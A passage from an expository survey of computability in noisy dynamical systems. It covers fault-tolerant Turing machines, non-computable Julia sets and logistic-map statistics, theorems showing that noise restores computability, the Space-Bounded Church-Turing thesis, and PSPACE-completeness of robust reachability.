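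The time overhead grows more slowly than any power of t, but it can still be large. The theorem does not give the value of α₂. If α₂ = 1 and the logarithms are natural, a computation of a million steps would take about a thousand times as long.

Undecidability therefore remains when faults occur at the head at a small constant rate. By the same argument as for the halting problem, no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether this machine's output cell will mostly show 0 or 1 in the long run.

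Restricting faults to the processor may not be enough to make a counter machine reliable. This machine has a control unit and a few counters that hold whole numbers, and two counters are enough for universal computation. Çapuni and Gács think reliable computation is probably impossible if faults can change the internal state or change any counter by 1, but they have no proof.

Such a machine can still store information. Suppose ten of its 20 counters start at 0 and the other ten start at a large number. Whenever exactly ten counters are at 0, the machine adds 1 to the others. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from every counter that is not at 0. If a fault raises a counter from 0 to 1, this subtraction returns it to 0, while the large counters keep growing in the long run. With high probability, the machine permanently stores which ten counters started at 0, which is about 17 bits of information.

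### Decaying memory and a faulty processor

| | Asarin and Bouajjani | Asarin and Collins | Çapuni and Gács |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | symbols more than n cells from the head | every symbol on the tape | the head's own actions |
| Kind of error | worst-case | random, with probability ε per cell and step | random, with probability at most ε per step |
| What stays correct | the control unit and nearby symbols | the control unit | symbols away from the head |
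| At a fixed noise level | acceptance is decidable | the probability of accepting is computable | any computation can run reliably if ε is small enough |
| As the noise falls to zero | an algorithm can confirm non-acceptance, but not always acceptance | machines can decide exactly the Δ2 questions | the chance of a wrong answer falls at least in proportion to ε |

The results for the two kinds of random noise differ partly because they address different questions. Asarin and Collins study machines that halt, so one unlucky run of errors can end the computation permanently. Random faults at the head could also eventually drive a machine into a halting state if it had one. The machine of Çapuni and Gács has no halting state. It keeps repairing its tape after it has written the answer, and the theorem concerns the contents of its output cell from then on. The computability theorem for decaying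 tapes therefore does not by itself prove that such a tape must lose its information.

This loss is to be expected for the same reason as with the single repair device described earlier. At every step, noise damages a constant fraction of the tape, but one head can correct only a constant number of cells. Çapuni and Gács conclude that reliable computation seems impossible in this case.

Adding copies helps only if the memory is small. Suppose ε = 10⁻⁶ and a head with a perfect control unit goes round a loop of tape, visiting one cell per step and correcting the copies of each bit by majority vote. If the loop stores 1,000 bits in three copies each, a round takes 3,000 steps, and each copy has a 0.3% chance of being wrong when the head returns. On average, the memory loses a bit after about 110,000 steps. With 31 copies of each bit, a round takes longer, but the memory lasts more than 10¹⁷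 steps.

If a million bits are stored in three copies each, the head takes three million steps to visit every copy. When it returns to a copy, that copy has only a 50.1% chance of being correct. Adding more copies lengthens the time between visits, so each copy decays further. One head can therefore maintain at most roughly 1/ε cells, which is too few for a computation that needs ever more memory.

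Çapuni and Gács suggest studying machines with more parallelism than a Turing machine but less than a cellular automaton. In the example with 31 copies, one reliable head for every 31,000 cells would give each bit the same protection on a tape of any length.

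## 2006 to 2020: uncomputable long-run statistics and how noise restores them

No algorithm can decide, for every starting point of one of Moore's maps, whether the point ever reaches a given region. Between 2006 and 2020, mathematicians found simple maps for which no algorithm can compute even the distribution of long-run behaviour, although long-run frequencies might seem easier to compute because rare events hardly affect them. In most of these maps, the uncomputability comes from details of the rule so fine that no algorithm can tell when it has examined enough of them, rather than from running a program.

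### Julia sets that no program can draw

The earliest of these results is about a set rather than a distribution. The rule z → z² + c acts on complex numbers, which correspond to points in a plane. The starting points whose orbits stay within a bounded area form the filled Julia set, and its boundary is the Julia set. A set is computable if a program can draw it correctly at any resolution. The program can read any finite number of digits of c before finishing each picture.

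In *Non-computable Julia sets* (2006), Mark Braverman and Michael Yampolsky proved that for some values of c, no program can draw the Julia set of z² + c to every requested precision. Their proof uses Siegel disks, which are regions inside some filled Julia sets where the polynomial acts like a rotation. According to *Non-computable impressions of computable external rays of quadratic polynomials* (2014), every quadratic polynomial with an uncomputable Julia set has a Siegel disk.

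Let θ be the angle of the rotation as a fraction of a full turn, written as

θ = 1/(r₁ + 1/(r₂ + 1/(r₃ + …))),

where each r is a positive whole number. If every r is 1, θ is about 0.618. Changing r₃₀ then moves θ by less than 10⁻¹², however large the new value is, but a large enough value shrinks the disk to almost nothing.

A program that draws the picture for θ ≈ 0.618 reads only finitely many digits of θ. A large enough increase in an r that affects only later digits makes the disk visibly smaller than in the picture. The program still reads the same digits and draws the same picture, which is now wrong. Repeating this for every program, with later and later r's and smaller and smaller reductions, gives a θ for which every program fails, while the disk keeps at least half its original size.

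The statistics on a Julia set can be computable even if the set is not. Almost every point has two predecessors under the rule, so tracing a point back n steps gives 2ⁿ points. Their distribution approaches an invariant measure on the Julia set, and *Dynamical systems, simulation, abstract computation* (2011) reports that this measure is always computable. An algorithm can use the measure to confirm that a small square contains part of the Julia set, because any such square has positive probability, but not to confirm that a square contains none of it, because the probability might be positive but too small to have been detected yet.

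### An uncomputable resting point

Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2009) found computable maps with uncomputable long-run statistics in *Dynamics and abstract computability*. One of these maps uses an uncomputable number τ between 0 and 1. An algorithm can list increasing lower bounds τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, … that converge to τ, but no algorithm can tell how far they still have to rise. One such τ is the sum p from the section on zero-noise limits, whose binary digits record which programs halt.

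The map is

T(x) = ½ max(x, τ₁) + ¼ max(x, τ₂) + ⅛ max(x, τ₃) + …

An algorithm can compute T(x) to any accuracy, because the terms after the nth change the result by at most 2⁻ⁿ. If x is below τ, some of the lower bounds exceed x and make T(x) greater than x; otherwise T(x) = x. Every starting point below τ therefore converges to τ, and the point mass at τ is a physical measure. This measure is uncomputable because computing it would mean computing τ.

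Suppose the first 59 lower bounds are all 0.3 and the rest are 0.4. An algorithm that has examined only the first 59 can approximate the map to within 2⁻⁵⁹, but its estimate of the resting point is off by 0.1. At 0.3, the remaining terms push the state up by about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per step, which without noise is enough to carry it eventually to 0.4.

This map also has computable invariant measures, such as the point mass at 1. Every computable map of an interval has at least one, because an algorithm can find a fixed point. However, Galatolo and his co-authors built a computable map of a circle with no computable invariant measure. They started from a closed set K that contains no computable number, although an algorithm can list the gaps in it. Their map leaves the points of K where they are and moves every other point forwards towards the next point of K. Every invariant measure of the map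 therefore has all its probability on K. If one were computable, an algorithm could compute a number in K by repeatedly choosing smaller intervals with positive probability, which is impossible.

Many familiar systems do not have this problem. Galatolo and colleagues proved that if a computable, continuous map of a closed, bounded region has only one invariant measure, that measure is computable. An algorithm can find it with the elimination method described earlier for noisy systems, which discards every distribution that the rule changes. The method also works if the measure is the only invariant one in a suitable class, such as measures with a bounded density. It fails for τ because the point masses just above τ are invariant too, so elimination never separates the physical measure from them.

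### Logistic maps that defeat every algorithm

These examples put an uncomputable number or set into the map by design. Rojas and Yampolsky (2019), in *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, showed that the logistic map x → ax(1 − x) can have uncomputable statistics too. For certain values of a, almost every starting point leads to the same long-run distribution, but no algorithm can compute it, even one that can read a to any precision.

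Their construction uses values of a between about 3.85 and 4, where the map has infinitely many repelling cycles. An orbit that starts exactly on a repelling cycle stays there, but one that starts nearby moves away. If each circuit triples the distance, an orbit that comes within 10⁻³⁰ of a cycle stays near it for about 63 circuits. For the chosen maps, almost every orbit has the same long-run frequencies as the orbit of the map's peak, x = 1/2. Small adjustments to a can steer that orbit closer and closer to chosen cycles, so it spends any desired share of its time near each one.

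Rojas and Yampolsky describe the choice of a as a game between a player and all possible algorithms:

1. The player numbers the cycles and groups them in pairs. The first pair always gets half of the probability, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The player can still choose how to divide each pair's share between its two cycles.
2. The player asks the first algorithm for the probability near cycle 1, to within 0.005. The algorithm reads some digits of a and gives an answer.
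3. If the answer is at most 1/4, the player gives the pair's whole share to cycle 1, so the correct answer is about 1/2. If it is more than 1/4, the player gives the share to cycle 2, so the correct answer is about 0.
4. The player can do this by changing only digits of a that the algorithm did not read. The algorithm would therefore give the same answer for the new a, and that answer is wrong.
5. The player then uses the second pair against the second algorithm, and so on. Each change to a is small enough to leave the earlier algorithms' answers wrong.

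The digits converge to a value of a for which every algorithm fails. The proof did not show how to compute such an a, but Rojas and Yampolsky (2025) later proved in *Ulam meets Turing* that some of these values are computable.

### Why sampling does not help

Scientists usually estimate long-run statistics by simulating a system from randomly chosen starting points and averaging the results. This is the Monte Carlo method, which Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann developed in 1946. For the logistic maps above, one random starting point would be enough in principle, because the averages along almost every orbit converge to the correct distribution.

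No algorithm can calculate how many steps a simulation needs to reach a given accuracy. If one could, it could compute the distribution by simulating that many steps from a large number of starting points, and no algorithm can compute the distribution. The averages may look stable after a billion steps, but the trajectory may still go on to spend much longer near another cycle.

By contrast, if an ergodic measure is computable, an algorithm can calculate how fast averages converge to it, as *Dynamical systems, simulation, abstract computation* explains. An invariant measure is *ergodic* in this sense if it is not a mixture of other invariant measures. (For cellular automata, the word has the different meaning given earlier.)

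Rojas and Yampolsky describe their examples as rare among logistic maps. They suspect that such maps may be common in families with more variables or parameters, but it is an open question whether anyone is likely to encounter one in practice.

The construction fails under noise because noise limits how long an orbit can stay near a repelling cycle. Random errors of about 0.001 soon push an orbit at least about that far from the cycle. The distance then triples at every circuit, so the orbit leaves after about six more circuits, and the player can no longer use a very distant digit of a to arrange a very long visit.

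### Theorem A: noise leaves finitely many regions

In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, first presented in 2012, Braverman and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Theorem A applies when the rule f is computable and the states fill a closed, bounded region of d-dimensional space. At each step, the state moves from x to a random point chosen uniformly from the ball of radius ε around f(x). For almost every ε > 0, all the ergodic measures of the noisy system are computable. The result also holds for non-uniform noise that has a density and a computable distribution.

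Every ergodic measure of the noisy system covers at least one ball of radius ε, because the next state can be anywhere in the ball around f(x). Two ergodic measures cannot share a ball, because a state in it would have two different long-run distributions. On a circle of length 1 with ε = 0.01, each ball is an arc of length 0.02, so there are at most 50 ergodic measures. Without noise, there can be infinitely many, some arbitrarily close together, as in the example with τ.

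The rule x → x − 0.05 sin(4πx) on this circle pulls the state towards two resting points, 0 and 1/2, by at most 0.05 per step. If ε = 0.04, a state that starts at 0 stays within about 0.074 of it. A state that starts up to 0.176 away also ends up in this region, whatever errors occur. The same is true around 1/2. The system therefore has two ergodic measures, one in each region, with a safety margin of about 0.1 on each side of each region.

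The algorithm finds such regions by exhaustive search:

1. It covers the space with small cells. For each cell, it makes a list of cells that the noisy system can reach in one step from every point of that cell, and a longer list of cells that it might reach from some point.
2. It uses the shorter lists to find groups of cells that the state can keep returning to, and merges groups that overlap.
3. It uses the longer lists to check whether two groups could lead to the same cell. If they could, it starts again with smaller cells. If not, it has separated the regions, and each contains exactly one ergodic measure.
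4. Within each region, it finds the measure by elimination, as in the case of a single invariant measure.

This method is far too slow to use. With 100 cells and probabilities in steps of 1%, there are about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ distributions to consider.

### The noise levels that Theorem A leaves out

"Almost every ε" means all but a countable set of exceptions. In the example, the exception is ε = 0.05, where the largest error exactly balances the strongest pull. The two regions are still closed, but any extra noise would let the state escape. Because the algorithm works with finite accuracy, it can never confirm that the regions are closed, and it keeps trying smaller cells forever. The measures may still be computable in another way, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

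Raising the noise level ε can merge regions but cannot create new ones, so the number of ergodic measures never increases with ε. The exceptions can occur only at values of ε where this number drops. On the circle, there are at most 50 ergodic measures at ε = 0.01 and always at least one, so there are at most 49 exceptional values above 0.01. A noise level picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being an exception, although a round number such as 0.05 could be one.

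Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it can move the system from any state to any other, so the system has exactly one invariant measure at every noise level.

### Theorem B: a matrix instead of a search

Theorem B gives a faster method for systems with a single invariant measure, assuming that an algorithm can compute f in polynomial time. The method cuts the space into equal cells, computes where f sends the centre of each one, and builds a matrix of transition probabilities. If cell j lies safely inside the noise ball around the image of cell i, the entry for moving from i to j is the volume of a cell divided by the volume of the ball. Otherwise, the entry is zero. The matrix's stationary vector, which the matrix only rescales, approximates the long-run distribution.

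Suppose a circle is divided into 10,000 cells, ε = 0.01, and f at most doubles distances. The noise then covers an arc of 200 cells, so every non-zero matrix entry is 1/200. The position of the arc is uncertain by up to three cells at each end, and the method leaves these cells out, so each row adds up to about 0.97 instead of 1. Using cells a tenth of the size reduces the loss from 3% to 0.3%.

How much this loss matters depends on how quickly the noise removes the influence of the starting distribution. If each step removes only a tenth of the difference between two starting distributions, a 3% loss can cause an error of up to 30% in the final probabilities.

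For an accuracy of α, the running time is polynomial in 1/α and therefore exponential in the number of digits, because every extra digit requires smaller cells. If the error is proportional to the cell width, each extra decimal digit takes ten times as many cells in one dimension and a thousand times as many in three. Braverman and colleagues note that the memory required can be only polynomial in the number of digits, because a program can recompute matrix entries when it needs them instead of storing them all.

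### Theorem C: many digits at low cost

Theorem C avoids the exponential running time when the noise is Gaussian, the required accuracy is finer than the noise level, and an algorithm can efficiently calculate certain integrals involving f. The running time is then polynomial in the number of digits.

A single step of Gaussian noise turns any distribution into one with a very smooth density. Within a small enough cell, this density exactly equals its Taylor series, a sum of multiples of powers of x. To be more accurate, the algorithm can therefore keep the same cells and use more terms. It starts with any smooth density and repeatedly applies the noisy rule to the terms it keeps.

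If each added term halves the error, each extra decimal digit takes three or four more terms per cell. With 100 cells, 20 digits would require about 67 terms per cell, or 6,700 numbers in total, whereas the method of Theorem B would need on the order of 10²⁰ cells. The number of steps also grows only in proportion to the number of digits, because each step reduces the remaining influence of the starting density by at least a fixed factor.

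The theorem would also hold for any other noise whose density is as regular as the Gaussian's. It does not cover uniform noise, because the density of uniform noise drops suddenly to zero at the edge of the ball. Braverman and colleagues proved the theorem only in one dimension but say the proof extends easily to more.

### What the constants hide

The running times in Theorems B and C include constants that depend on the system and the noise level. The theorems do not bound these constants, which can be large enough to make the computation impossible in practice.

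One reason is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does when researchers compute a quasi-potential on a grid.

Mixing can also be slow. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on an interval of length 1, the paper's general argument guarantees only that each step removes about one part in 10²¹⁷⁰ of the difference between two starting distributions. The bound is this weak because it covers any map, including one where the noise must carry the state across the whole interval in one step. In most systems the effect of the starting state fades far sooner, although in metastable ones it can still fade extremely slowly.

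The sine rule on the circle also mixes slowly just above its exceptional noise level. At ε = 0.051, the two regions merge and the single long-run distribution gives half the probability to each side, but crossing from 0 to the halfway point at 1/4 takes more than 40 steps even if every error has the maximum size and points the right way. As in other metastable systems, the correct long-run distribution would therefore be a poor forecast for any practical period.

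### Why the space must be bounded and the rule known

In an unbounded space, a noisy system may have no long-run distribution to compute. If a state on an infinite line follows the rule x → x, random errors accumulate and its probability distribution spreads out without limit. The argument that there are only finitely many ergodic measures also fails, because infinitely many disjoint balls of radius ε fit into an unbounded space.

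Noise does not help if the rule itself is uncomputable. Suppose f sends every state to τ, the uncomputable number from the earlier example. With noise, the long-run distribution is uniform over the interval from τ − ε to τ + ε, so anyone who could compute the distribution could find τ from its midpoint. Theorem A does not apply because no algorithm can compute f. The map T is different because an algorithm can compute T to any accuracy, even though no algorithm can compute τ. With ε = 0.01, the push of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per step has almost no effect on T's long-run distribution, so an algorithm approximating that distribution can ignore the push.

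The theorems also require an explicit program for f. They do not show how to predict a system from observations when its rule is unknown, and any error in an estimated rule adds to the error in the computed distribution.

### The conjecture that uncomputability is never robust

Braverman and colleagues proposed a more general principle: "In finite-dimensional systems non-computable phenomena are not robust." They pointed out that a small amount of noise removes the uncomputability in several earlier examples, including Moore's maps and the uncomputable Julia sets. They knew of no way to build an error-tolerant Turing machine from a system with finitely many variables. An ordinary computer is not a counterexample, because it would need unlimited storage, which would make it infinite-dimensional. The noisy cellular automata of Toom and Gács are not counterexamples either, because they need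 infinitely many cells to keep information forever.

As worded, however, the conjecture seems too broad. Some smooth systems with finitely many variables and an unbounded state space can simulate a Turing machine despite errors of a fixed size (see the section on noisy Turing machines). The conjecture is more plausible for bounded systems, and Theorem A proves a version of it for long-run statistics under random noise at almost every noise level. The theorem does not cover worst-case errors or whether a system will ever reach a given state.

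## 2015 to 2026: how hard prediction remains once it is decidable

Theorems A to C show that the long-run statistics of many noisy systems are computable, but computing them may still take far too long. In 2015, Braverman, Rojas and Jonathan Schneider proposed a general limit on this difficulty, which depends on how much information about a system's present state remains after the noise of the next step.

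### Memory as information that survives a step

The mutual information between two random quantities is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If a bit records a fair coin toss and then flips with probability 0.1, it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Braverman and colleagues define a system's memory as the maximum mutual information between its state at one step and its state at the next, over all probability distributions for the earlier state. A system with N states has a memory of at most log₂ N bits. A million stored bits that each flip with probability 0.001 have a memory of about 989,000 bits.

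For a state X on the interval from 0 to 1, the mutual information is

I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁) = H(Xₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ).

Here H is the entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. A uniform distribution over a stretch of length w has entropy log₂ w. The next state spreads over at most the whole interval, so the first term is at most log₂ 1, which is 0. Given the present state, the next state is uniform over a stretch of length 2ε, ignoring the ends of the interval, so the second term is log₂(2ε). The memory is therefore at most about log₂(1/(2ε)), and it grows as log(1/ε) when the noise weakens, so halving the noise adds only one bit.

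At ε = 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, the formula gives 19 bits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε gives about 18 bits, so both are roughly 20. A rule that leaves the state unchanged comes close to this limit, but one that sends every state to the same point has no memory.

In continuous time, the definition uses the information that survives for a period Δt short enough that nothing computationally complicated happens within it. An artificial system could escape any such limit by computing ever faster. Braverman and colleagues reply that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a logical operation, about 1.7 × 10⁻³⁴ seconds for a system with an average energy of one joule.

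### The Space-Bounded Church-Turing thesis

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can complete in finite time. The *Space-Bounded Church-Turing thesis* adds that a physical system with memory s can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with memory polynomial in s. This limit applies even if the system runs forever and its long-run distribution counts as the output.

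Earlier proposals of this kind mostly limited computing time, so they could not cover a system with unlimited time. Which problems a computer can solve also depends less on its type when the limit is on memory. Quantum computers are probably much faster than ordinary ones on some problems, but with polynomial memory the two can solve exactly the same problems. Braverman and colleagues therefore expect the thesis to hold for quantum systems too.

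The thesis is a conjecture about physics, so mathematics alone cannot prove it. Its main support is a stronger claim, the Simulation Assertion, which holds that a computer can calculate the system's long-run behaviour to n binary digits using memory polynomial in s + log n.

The Simulation Assertion is false as a claim about every mathematical system. For example, the rule from the previous section that sends every state to the uncomputable number τ has no memory, but no algorithm can compute its long-run distribution under noise. In *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018) concede that artificial examples easily refute the assertion but argue that it holds for physically relevant systems. The weaker thesis might still be essentially right about such an example, because the system can't be used to compute anything except its own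 behaviour.

### Matching bounds for Gaussian noise

The 2018 paper proves the Simulation Assertion for an interval with Gaussian noise of size ε, provided the rule is easy to compute. Its algorithm finds the long-run distribution to within δ using memory polynomial in log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ). The algorithm behind Theorem C uses memory polynomial in 1/ε. At ε = 2⁻²⁰, 1/ε is about a million, while log₂(1/ε) is 20.

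The main obstacle was the number of steps. The general guarantee on mixing requires about e^(1/ε²) steps, and at ε = 2⁻²⁰ the exponent is about 10¹². Repeated squaring, which turns a matrix for one step into matrices for two steps, then four, then eight, and so on, would need more than a trillion rounds. Braverman and colleagues found a way to compute these powers using little memory.

The two-state chain from the opening section illustrates the method. Its matrix M of transition probabilities has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.7, the factors by which M rescales certain vectors. After E steps these factors become 1 and 0.7^E, and the second is practically zero when E is large. The straight line (10x − 7)/3 equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0.7, so M^E is almost exactly (10M − 7I)/3, where I is the identity matrix. For any large E, the probability of being in A after starting there is therefore almost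 exactly (10 × 0.9 − 7)/3 = 2/3. A matrix with n rows needs a polynomial of degree below n instead of a straight line.

Saving memory makes the algorithm slower, because it repeatedly recalculates numbers it has no room to store. Nobody knows whether every problem that can be solved with this little memory has a fast algorithm that uses equally little.

For the lower bound, Braverman and colleagues turned a Turing machine into a noisy system. If the machine has M bits of memory and S configurations, where S is about 2^M, the construction divides the interval into 2S² equal cells:

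- Each cell in the left half represents one configuration of the machine and a count of the steps so far. The rule sends it to the centre of the cell for the next configuration and count.
- If the machine accepts, the state moves through all the cells in the right half, one after another, and then returns to the starting configuration.
- If the machine rejects, or the count runs out, the state returns to the starting configuration at once.

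The noise is so weak compared with the width of a cell that it rarely sends the state to a wrong cell, and the state soon returns if it does. The system spends at least a third of its time in the right half if the machine accepts, and almost none there otherwise, so even a rough estimate of the long-run distribution shows whether the machine accepts. Some problems that a machine can solve with M bits of memory cannot be solved with much less, so computing the distribution takes memory at least proportional to M, and hence to log(1/ε). Replacing the jumps between cells with steep smooth steps gives the same result for smooth rules.

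The upper and lower bounds match only up to polynomial factors, and the constants are large. In the smooth version, ε is S⁻¹⁰, so a machine with 100 bits needs a noise level of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Twenty bits and two thousand bits

A single variable with ε = 2⁻²⁰ has about a million distinguishable states. A computer can easily store a table with one probability for each.

If a system has 100 variables, each with independent noise at this level, its state takes about 2,000 bits to specify, so it has about 2²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰², distinguishable states. A table with an entry for each is impossible, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

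The statistics are still computable in principle, because the algorithm's memory use is also polynomial in the number of variables. But one of its routines needs memory proportional to the seventh power of the logarithm of the matrix size. For a logarithm of 2,000, this is about 10²³ bits, ignoring constant factors.

If each of the 100 variables follows its own rule without affecting the others, 100 tables of a million entries describe the whole system. The difficulty arises only when the variables influence one another in ways that cannot be separated into small groups.

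The count of distinguishable states can also be too high because the dynamics spreads the noise. Suppose each step multiplies a small displacement from a resting point by 0.9 and adds noise with variance Δ. The total variance Q settles where Q = 0.81Q + Δ, which gives about 5.3Δ, so the noise blurs a region about 2.3 times as wide as a single step's error. Cvitanović and Lippolis (2012), in *Knowing when to stop*, use such calculations to decide how finely to divide a chaotic system's states. They follow longer and longer unstable cycles until the blurred regions around them overlap. In their tests on one-variable maps, a small matrix of transitions between these regions gives good estimates of long-run averages. They expect the method to work for systems with many variables if only a few directions are expanding.

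### Searching a space too large to store

Similar limits apply to deciding whether a system can ever reach a target under worst-case errors. The 2001 theorem showed that this question is decidable for robust systems, but it gave no bound on how small the errors might have to be to leave the answer unchanged.

Blanc and Bournez added such a limit in 2023. They call a system polynomially robust if, for some polynomial p, errors of size 2^(−p(n)) never change the answer to a question of length n. If p(n) = 5n, for example, errors of size 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must not change the answer to a question with 20 binary digits. They proved that reachability for such systems is in PSPACE, provided the states fill a bounded box and the rule is computable in polynomial time and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

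Like the 2001 algorithm, this one looks for a path of small cubes from start to target. With three variables and 100 binary digits each, there are 2³⁰⁰ cubes, far too many to store, but a single cube's label takes only 300 bits. To check for a path of at most 2³⁰⁰ steps from cube A to cube B, the algorithm tries every cube C as a possible midpoint. For each C, it checks in the same way for paths of at most half that length from A to C and from C to B. After 300 halvings, only single steps remain to be checked.

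At any moment, the algorithm in the proof only has to store a few labels for each of the 300 levels, or a few hundred thousand bits in total. However, trying up to 2³⁰⁰ midpoints at every level could take more than 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many to carry out.

Blanc and Bournez also studied systems whose answers depend only on trajectories of polynomial duration or length. Reachability in these systems can be decided in polynomial time. They conclude that, for systems in a bounded space, precision corresponds to a computer's memory and trajectory length to its running time.

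### Why errors do not cross the gaps

Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proved that deciding reachability for polynomially robust systems is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A faster method for every such system would therefore be a major surprise. The rule may be a smooth formula built from addition, subtraction, division by 2 and 3, and the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. The states fill a bounded box with rational corners, and the input length includes the number of digits of precision. Blanc and Bournez had already claimed the same hardness for piecewise-linear maps in 2023. Blanc's preprint adds smooth rules and versions for continuous time and for problems whose inputs are functions of real numbers.

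The proof encodes a Turing machine with S tape cells in base 4, much as in Moore's maps. It uses the digits 1 and 3 for the two symbols and 0 for a blank. If two tapes first differ at the third digit, where one has a 1 and the other a 3, that digit contributes 2 × 4⁻³ to the difference between their numbers. The later digits together can cancel at most half of this, so the numbers differ by at least 4⁻³. Without the restriction on digits there would be no such gap, because 0.0333… and 0.1 are the same number in base 4. Any two configurations of the whole machine are at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart.

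At every step, the rule corrects the machine's internal state by moving it back towards a whole number, but errors in the tape are not corrected and build up. Each move of the head multiplies the error in one half of the tape by 4 and divides the error in the other half by 4. Because the head never moves more than S cells from where it was, an error never grows by more than a factor of 4^S. After t steps, the total error is therefore at most (t + 1) · 4^S times the error added at each step.

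A machine with ten cells, three tape symbols including the blank, and 16 internal states has 16 × 10 × 3¹⁰ configurations, or about 9.4 million, counting the ten head positions. If it halts at all, it must do so within that many steps. If errors of 2⁻¹⁰¹ enter at each step and the formula's inaccuracy is equally small, the accumulated error stays below 10⁻¹⁷. Neighbouring configurations are at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the errors can't turn one configuration into another. The machine erases its tape before it halts, and from then on the rule shrinks the errors. The disturbed system therefore reaches the target region exactly when the machine accepts.

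This argument establishes robustness only for the starting points and targets that the encoding uses, although the paper's definition requires it for every pair of points in the box. The argument also fails for a machine with an unlimited tape, because the gap shrinks to zero as S grows and no fixed error size is small enough. Prediction with these errors is therefore still PSPACE-hard but no longer undecidable.

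### The apparent conflict with infinite automata

In 2015, Braverman and colleagues also claimed that any amount of noise makes all the ergodic measures of a compact system computable, even in infinitely many dimensions. Compactness generalises the condition that the states fill a closed, bounded region. The claim seems to conflict with the noisy automata of Toom and Gács, which keep information forever. An infinite grid whose cells have finitely many states is compact, and each cell adds a dimension, so the claim would cover these automata.

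A simple test case is a stack of infinitely many planes that each follow Toom's rule independently, where the kth plane starts with all 1s if program k halts and all 0s otherwise. If faults are rare enough, every plane mostly keeps its original value forever. The long-run statistics therefore show which programs halt, so no algorithm can compute them. Nobody could prepare this starting pattern, but the claim covers all ergodic measures, including any that cannot be reached from a state someone could prepare.

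The paper does not discuss these automata, but its definition of noise suggests an explanation. In its examples, the noise moves the whole state to a random point in a ball around the state the rule prescribes. There are then only finitely many ergodic measures to find, as in Theorem A, because each covers a ball of at least some minimum size.

Two patterns on an infinite grid are usually considered close if they agree on all cells near a chosen centre. A ball around the prescribed pattern then contains every pattern that matches it within, say, ten cells of the centre. Noise that spreads the state over such a ball is information-erasing because it randomises all the distant cells at every step. In three dimensions, only the 9,261 central cells can carry information forward, so the system has at most 9,261 bits of memory if each cell has two states.

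If faults instead flip each cell independently with probability 0.001, a plane of 0s has 0.1% 1s after one step and a plane of 1s has 99.9%. On an infinite plane, these outcomes can always be told apart, so their distributions do not overlap, however close the two planes are by the measure above. The stack of planes therefore has infinitely many separate long-run distributions, and a search that requires finitely many does not work. The stack's memory is also infinite, since every cell adds almost a whole bit, so the Space-Bounded Church-Turing thesis sets no limit on it.

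The claim about infinite dimensions is therefore plausible for noise that spreads the whole state over a ball, but not for every kind of small noise. The paper's general description requires only that the noise concentrate on the prescribed state as ε falls to zero. Independent faults also meet this condition, so the description is too broad for the theorem.

Infinite memory from one step to the next is not enough to keep information forever. A grid that never corrects its errors also passes on almost one bit per cell at each step, but it gradually loses all the information it started with.

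### Which forms of irreducibility survive

Noise that removes undecidability from a one-variable system can also make the system faster to predict than to simulate. If the system has a million distinguishable states, predicting the distribution 10³⁰ steps ahead takes about 100 successive squarings of a matrix with a million rows. This requires about 10²⁰ operations, whereas a direct simulation would take 10³⁰ steps. Wolfram's claim that the behaviour can be found only by simulation is therefore false for the statistics of such a system.

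Prediction can remain hard even under strong noise when a system has many variables. Suppose each of S variables stores one bit as a value near 0 or 1, and worst-case errors are at most 0.1. A rule that first rounds every variable to the nearer of 0 and 1 can run an S-bit computer indefinitely, as digital electronics does. Whether such a system ever reaches a given state is always decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-hard as S grows. The tolerated errors do not have to shrink as the computer gets larger, unlike in Blanc's construction. If the hardest problems in PSPACE need exponential time, as researchers believe, there is no general shortcut for predicting these systems.

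PSPACE-hardness is still weaker than Wolfram's irreducibility. A 100-bit machine can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats a configuration. A method that always predicted the result in 10¹⁵ steps would save almost all of that work, but if its running time grew as 2^(S/2) for a machine with S bits, it would still be exponential and therefore compatible with PSPACE-hardness. The hardness results also concern worst cases, so they don't show that a typical noisy system is difficult to predict.

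Undecidability survives noise only when the system has unlimited usable memory. Examples include infinite grids that correct their own faults and some smooth systems in unbounded space.

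## 2024 to 2026: which smooth systems can compute robustly, and how rare they are

Moore's maps and the computing fluid flows run a program correctly only from an exact starting point. Cotler and Rezchikov asked in 2024 which smooth systems with finitely many variables can run any program even if the starting point is slightly wrong. They first had to define precisely what it means for such a system to run a program.

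### When the decoder does the computing

Using a dynamical system as a computer requires an encoder, which turns each configuration of a Turing machine into a state of the system, and a decoder, which turns states back into configurations. The system simulates the machine if every state that decodes to a configuration moves, after a specified number of steps, to a state that decodes to the machine's next configuration.

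This definition admits too many systems if the decoder can be any function. Cotler and Rezchikov give the example of the rule (x, y) → (x/2, y) on a square. The starting point x = 1, y = 2⁻ⁿ represents the nth configuration of a universal machine. After three steps, x is 1/8. The decoder computes n from y and the number of steps from x, then runs the universal machine for three steps from the nth configuration and outputs the result. The output is always correct, even though the system only halves x at each step.

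Cotler and Rezchikov therefore require the decoder to finish within a time that depends only on the length of its output. The decoder in the example breaks this rule. Once the machine reaches a configuration that never changes, the output stays the same length, but the decoder must simulate one more step every time x halves. The encoder's running time must likewise depend only on the length of its input. Both can do exact arithmetic on real numbers, but any constants built into them must be computable.

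### Regions instead of points

Moore's encoding represents each configuration by a single point. Cotler and Rezchikov call a simulation robust if each configuration has a region of states, the encoder places the state inside this region, and the rule maps the entire region into the one for the next configuration. A small error in the starting position then doesn't change the simulated computation.

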